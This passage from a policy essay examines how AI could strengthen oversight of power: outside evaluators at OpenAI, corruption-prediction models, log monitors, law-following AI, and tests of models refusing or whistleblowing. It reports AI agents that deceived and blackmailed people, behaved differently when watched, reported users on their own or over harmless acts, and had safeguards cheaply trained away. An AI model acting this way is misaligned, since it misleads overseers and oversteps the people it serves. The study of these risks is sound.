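- Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

A model that carried out a chief executive's improper orders might pass all these assessments, because it would not be working against its developer. The assessors could still notice suspicious activity in the monitoring records they receive, but finding it isn't their job.

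The assessors also have less access than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI can withhold information for security or commercial reasons but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable.

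An engineer might want to tell Apollo that the chief executive has a private copy of a model. If she isn't on the approved list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with her. If she is, Apollo still can't publish what she says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. That could alert regulators, but they would not learn from it what the engineer had seen.

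OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to let them in voluntarily, but argues that the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. There are also good reasons to limit access, since unrestricted evaluators could leak trade secrets or help someone steal a dangerous model.

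OpenAI's firing of three employees in October may make others at the company more cautious about talking to evaluators. The company fired them for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed it had fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni, a co-author of Apollo's primer on internal deployment, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones.

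An evaluator could deter an executive without ever uncovering anything, as an auditor can. But the visits at OpenAI have a fixed length and an agreed scope, so an executive would know when to wait and which records to avoid. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. The evaluators can't order a company to do anything, so if they found that its chief executive was abusing his power, they would need directors, regulators or the public to act.

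## Can AI strengthen the checks on power?

OpenAI's outside evaluators are few and see only part of the company's records. Auditors, inspectors general and congressional staff have similar problems, some of which AI could ease. Overseers could use it to decide where to look for abuse, or to read records that are too long for any team of people to read. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse to take part in abuses, as soldiers and officials have sometimes refused.

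### Predicting where corruption is

Brazil chose towns for audit by lottery, regardless of where corruption was likely. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy*, Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2021) tested whether a computer could choose better. They collected the budgets of Brazil's 5,563 municipalities from 2001 to 2012, which covered 797 categories of spending, revenue, assets and debts, and matched them with audits of 1,481 municipalities. They counted a municipality as corrupt if auditors had found a severe irregularity such as fraud, illegal procurement or inflated invoices. By this definition, 42 per cent of those audited were corrupt at their first audit.

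The model consists of dozens of decision trees. Each tree sorts budgets by a series of questions, such as whether property tax revenue exceeds a certain sum, to reach a prediction. Each new tree corrects errors that the earlier ones made. Ash and colleagues trained the model on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest.

The model was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for always guessing "not corrupt". Given one corrupt case and one clean one, it ranked the corrupt one as riskier 78 per cent of the time. But it is a poor basis for accusing anyone, because 28 per cent of the cases it labelled corrupt were clean. It also missed 44 per cent of the corrupt cases. Both error rates are from the online appendix by Ash and colleagues.

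The test was also too easy. One audit covers several years of budgets, so the test often included municipalities whose budgets from other years were in the training data. For municipalities that were not in the training data, the model's accuracy fell to 62.5 per cent, and it ranked pairs correctly only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Auditors, however, only need a good list of places to visit, not a verdict on every town. In an average year, 203 random audits found 95 corrupt municipalities. In a simulation, auditing the 203 municipalities with the highest predicted risk would have found about 168. Alternatively, the government could have found 95 with 111 audits. Targeting would have raised a corrupt municipality's chance of being audited in a given year from 3.6 to 6.7 per cent. In the version they published in 2025, Ash and colleagues also report that targeting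 could find almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as random audits.

That is probably optimistic. Ash and colleagues report similar gains from the version of the model that had never seen the municipalities it judged, which is surprising because that version ranked them much less accurately. They also point out that a lottery is easy to improve on, and that experienced auditors choosing by hand might do better than a lottery too. The simulation also assumes that mayors keep budgeting as before. Once mayors know about the model, they could move theft into categories that don't raise their scores, and a mayor who learned that his score was low might steal more. Ash and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some random audits, so that every mayor faces some risk and the model gets fresh data.

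Whoever controls the model could also misuse it. Ash and colleagues note that the scores could be used to avoid finding corruption, since auditing the municipalities with the lowest scores would find it in only 3 per cent of them. A government could protect its friends this way and call the choice scientific. Favouritism between parties is easier to prevent, because auditors can rank municipalities separately within each mayor's party and audit the same share of each party's municipalities. With this restriction, 84 per cent of audits find corruption, compared with 86 per cent without it.

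The lottery produced an unbiased set of examples for training a model, an advantage other countries can't easily copy. *Predicting Politicians' Misconduct*, a similar project in Colombia, had to use the inspector general's disciplinary cases against mayors, so its model may partly predict whom the inspector general pursues. *What Predicts Corruption?* (Colonnelli, Gallego and Prem, 2019) predicted corruption in Brazilian municipalities from features such as private business activity and education, without relying on budgets. This method would not transfer to self-coups and similar power grabs, because nobody has a thousand randomly checked examples of them.

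### What audit offices use now

Brazil's auditors already use a program called ALICE to check about 500 government tenders a day and flag suspicious ones. Because ALICE checks tenders before the government signs the contracts, auditors can step in within days, rather than years later as in the lottery audits. CGU's *Relatório de Gestão 2025*, the annual report of the Comptroller-General's office, says ALICE contributed to 70 financial benefits worth 2.98 billion reais. This is the office's own figure, and a cancelled tender may have been a mistake rather than an attempt to steal.

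Some of ALICE's alerts are wrong. *Matriz de Evidências*, a review of the alerts by Brazil's Defence Ministry, describes one about a military hospital's requirement that bidders hold a professional registration. The reviewers found that the hospital would ask for the registration only after awarding the contract, and that it had not excluded any company for lacking one.

Other audit offices are less advanced. Lithuania's audit office uses a tool, Finauto, that applies fixed rules to find duplicate payments, negative expenses and entries made after the accounts have closed, according to the National Audit Office of Lithuania's *Robotic auditing already in Lithuania*. In May 2026, India's national auditor was still developing a platform based on a large language model, according to News Arena's *CAG taps AI, machine learning to improve public auditing quality* (2026). The OECD's *The state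 of artificial intelligence in public audit*, which consulted 15 audit institutions, found many experiments but little that works at full scale, mainly because data are scattered and few staff have technical skills.

These tools are designed to detect wasted or stolen money. They would not flag a president's use of AI to compile files on journalists unless it also involved a procurement violation.

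### Reading the logs

A minister who asks ten clerks to compile files on journalists may put nothing in writing, but an AI system doing the same work can record every instruction it receives. Several proposals would legally require agencies to keep such logs, and another AI system could then read them all.

The monitor might then score each session by how much it resembles an abuse. Sessions above a threshold would go to a human reviewer, who would see the exchange without names. If she thought it looked improper, she would ask a judge or a legislative committee for permission to find out who gave the instruction. Investigators would then question that person and, if necessary, seek an order to stop. The same arrangement could cover a company's internal use of its own models, with a regulator or an outside evaluator doing the review.

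Most of the alarms will be false, because abuse is rare. Suppose that an agency has 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are abuses, and that the monitor catches 90 per cent of the abuses and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. It will raise 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. In general, if π is the share of sessions that are abuses, s the share of abuses the monitor catches and f the share of innocent sessions it flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

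πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

which here is 0.9 per cent. At 15 minutes per alarm, the reviewers would need about 2,500 hours. One team could manage that if the million sessions took a year, but if the agency had a million sessions a day, it would need more than 300 full-time reviewers.

The table compares some ways of reducing the burden, again with invented numbers.

| Method | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
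|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| A higher threshold, which catches 60% of abuses and wrongly flags 0.1% | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |
| A second, equally accurate monitor whose errors are unrelated to the first one's | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| A second monitor that repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |

A second monitor helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first, but hardly at all if it makes the same ones. Two monitors built on the same model would probably share many mistakes, which is a good reason to buy them from different suppliers.

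Reviewers can also count alarms per person, since an abuse will often take many sessions. If an official uses the system 30 times to track his opponents, the monitor should flag about 27 of those sessions, while an official with 30 innocent sessions has only a 0.3 per cent chance of setting off three or more alarms. But false alarms won't fall at random, which makes this method less reliable. An analyst whose job is to track terrorists, for example, may set off the monitor every day. A careful abuser could also spread the work over many accounts.

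The ten abuses that the monitor misses are hard to find by any method. Reviewers who read 1,000 randomly chosen sessions that raised no alarm would have only about a 1 per cent chance of finding one of the ten. A better way to measure how much the monitor misses is to plant invented abuses in the logs and see how many it catches. Planted cases would also show whether the reviewers still read carefully after hundreds of false alarms.

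A false alarm may take up only fifteen minutes of a reviewer's time, but it could end an official's career if someone leaks it or treats the score as proof. The OECD's *AI in fighting corruption and promoting public integrity* recommends that people keep final authority over sensitive decisions, that those affected be able to challenge the decisions, and that investigators document how they obtained any evidence from AI. These safeguards slow the response. An overseer could reasonably accept weaker evidence for a step that is easy to reverse, such as suspending an account for a day, than for a dismissal.

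### Helping courts and legislatures understand

Even an honest overseer may not understand what an agency is doing. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that governments need expertise to deal with complicated problems, but that this expertise makes their decisions hard for judges, legislators and citizens to follow. Courts have responded by demanding reasons and records, but these have grown so long that few people can read them. The US Environmental Protection Agency took three years, processed 700,000 comments and published a 200-page preamble to change one number in its air-quality standard for fine particles.

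Caputo thinks AI could make such records readable. A judge could ask which assumptions a conclusion depends on, and a committee's staff could search the whole record for evidence that the agency had ignored. American agencies also reported more than 3,600 uses of AI of their own, 445 of them high-impact, so he proposes three rules for overseeing those:

- Each system would have a dossier that records its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions.
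- If an update to a system in effect changed the rule it applies, the agency would have to go through the legal process for changing a rule.
- Courts would defer to an agency that had audited its AI properly, instead of deferring to its expertise.

A dossier might have helped in Australia, where the method behind Robodebt was simple enough for any lawyer to question once it was written down. But officials there withheld legal advice against the scheme from the ombudsman, and they could have withheld a dossier too. The third rule depends heavily on who does the audit. A president who had replaced the inspectors general could get a favourable audit from one of the replacements, and the courts would then defer to it.

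### AI that refuses

So far, AI has only helped people find abuses, but it could also refuse to carry them out. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents, systems that do computer-based work as competently as human experts, should obey the law even when the people they work for tell them not to. Such an agent would be loyal to its employer within the law. For example, it would draft a minister's speeches and negotiate her contracts, but would refuse to hack a rival's email.

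O'Keefe and colleagues would rely on modern AI systems' ability to read laws as people do, instead of translating statutes into computer code as earlier scholars imagined. They would start with the most important rules, such as core parts of criminal and constitutional law, and with the settings where a breach would do the most harm, above all government. They would also place legal duties directly on AI agents, without giving the agents the rights of a person. A shorter essay, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), argues that governments should verify that agents obey the law before entrusting them with official power.

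The proposal would restore some of the protection that a leader removes when he replaces people with machines. But copies of one model don't decide independently, unlike the 100 officers in the earlier drone example. If the model has a 5 per cent chance of refusing and all 100 copies respond alike, the chance that all of them obey is 95 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for the officers. Refusal by AI therefore protects people only if it is very reliable, or if the government uses several different models.

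In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds law-following AI legally workable but doubts that it is technically feasible. In experiments, AI agents have deceived and blackmailed people despite instructions not to. An agent might therefore obey the law while its developers test it and break the law when nobody is watching. She recommends tests to catch such agents and monitoring after deployment, which would depend on the logs.

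### What developers tell their models

AI companies already have rules of this kind. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the many people whose cooperation power grabs have traditionally needed, and to refuse even if Anthropic makes the request. The absolute ban covers only flagrant attempts. In less extreme cases, Claude has to judge whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, remains accountable to courts, elections or the press, and is acting openly.

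The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says that nobody should use its models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes. It also tells the models not to break the law. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants its models to report users to the authorities on their own initiative. OpenAI lists whistleblowing among the goals a model must not adopt by itself. Anthropic accepts that such reporting could be right in principle, but considers Claude's judgement not yet good enough and the potential harm from mistakes too great. Claude may still object or refuse to continue.

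An AI model that refuses to help with an abuse but tells no one only delays it, because the leader can look for another system that will obey. Sending the refusal to a reviewer would do more to deter the leader. The agency could arrange in advance for certain refusals to go automatically to an outside overseer, so the model would not have to choose whom to tell.

### Do models refuse or report wrongdoing?

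Published tests give mixed results. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people and AI models to report die rolls on behalf of someone who would earn more from higher numbers. When that person explicitly told them to cheat, most of the human agents refused, even though they would have been paid for obeying, while the AI models mostly obeyed. General warnings against cheating did little to stop the models, and an explicit ban on cheating in that particular task worked best. The stakes were small, and newer models might refuse more often than the 2024 models tested. Still, a government that replaced its clerks with these models would have met far fewer refusals when it gave dishonest orders.

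Models sometimes report wrongdoing as well as refusing to take part in it. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it placed the model in a fictional drug company that was falsifying trial data, gave it access to email and told it to act boldly. Claude wrote to the US drug regulator and to an inspector general. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues staged a range of such cases and found that how often models reported wrongdoing varied widely between model families. Models reported much more often when told to act morally, and less often when given a more complicated task or a detailed procedure to follow.

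AI whistleblowers may be hard to rely on because the person who writes their instructions could be the one abusing power. That person can make a report less likely by leaving out any mention of morality and dividing the work into complicated steps. Models also report harmless conduct. In tests with Petri, an automated testing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, some models tried to report companies for pouring clean water into the sea or putting sugar in sweets. If a million copies did this, a regulator would receive more complaints than it could handle.

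Most of these tests concern company fraud or petty cheating, so they provide little evidence of whether a model would recognise a power grab that someone had divided into hundreds of ordinary requests, such as requests for a staffing plan, a budget or a list of radio stations.

### If the owner changes the model or the law

An owner who dislikes a model's refusals can retrain it, sometimes very cheaply. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from one of OpenAI's models by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. A government could also ask for a special version from the start. Anthropic says that its constitution applies to the Claude models it offers to the general public, and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Since the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier that builds in refusals the Pentagon dislikes also risks losing its contracts.

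Someone has to retrain the model, and tests can reveal the resulting changes. A law could require agencies to repeat the tests after every update and have someone outside the chain of command approve the update. Using several independent suppliers would make secret changes even harder. If one company provides the agents and another provides the monitor, a chief executive at the first company who plants a hidden loyalty in the agents doesn't control the system that reads their logs. But a leader who can pressure every supplier at once, or who has his own developers, could get around this separation.

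A leader could also change the law. An AI system that followed Hungarian law in 2011 would have helped Fidesz draft its new constitution, because the party had enough votes to adopt one. In other cases the law is unclear, and a law-following system might have to choose between the president's reading of it and a court's. If the system decided for itself, its developer would gain influence over a constitutional dispute.

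Anthropic tries to make Claude support checks and balances whether or not current law requires them. This might help against a leader like Orbán, but it is open to Hegseth's objection that nobody elected the company. O'Keefe and colleagues' approach is easier to defend to voters, because legislators and courts write the rules, but it doesn't address abuses that the law allows. The two approaches could work together if AI systems refused only clear breaches of law and obvious attempts to seize power, and sent doubtful cases to a court. The court would have to answer within hours, which few courts do now.

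### Equal tools for the overseers

An overseer with a weak AI model may have trouble checking an executive with a strong one, and audit offices have small budgets. A group of European audit offices examined how governments are preparing for AI. Their report, EUROSAI's *2026 Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), concludes that auditors themselves need the skills and tools to audit AI.

Overseers may not need to be as capable as the systems they watch, because checking work can be easier than doing it. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues had a strong model write programs, some with hidden flaws that would let an attacker in. They used a weaker model to check or rewrite the code, with a little help from human experts, and this worked substantially better than simpler safeguards. However, the weaker model saw every program before anyone used it, and nobody could order it to ignore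 any of them, advantages that a real overseer might lack.

Forethought recommends sharing powerful AI with several independent groups, so that no small group has sole access. These could include legislatures and courts. Congress could require any company that gives a new model to the executive branch to offer the same version to the Government Accountability Office, congressional committees and the federal courts on the same day, and could fund the computing. The overseers would have to run the model on machines that the executive doesn't control, because otherwise officials could read their questions and learn what they were investigating.

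Equal access has its own dangers. More copies of a powerful model mean more chances for a spy to steal one, and a committee chairman could use his access to search for embarrassing material about his opponents. His sessions would need to be logged too, and reviewed by someone who doesn't work for him.
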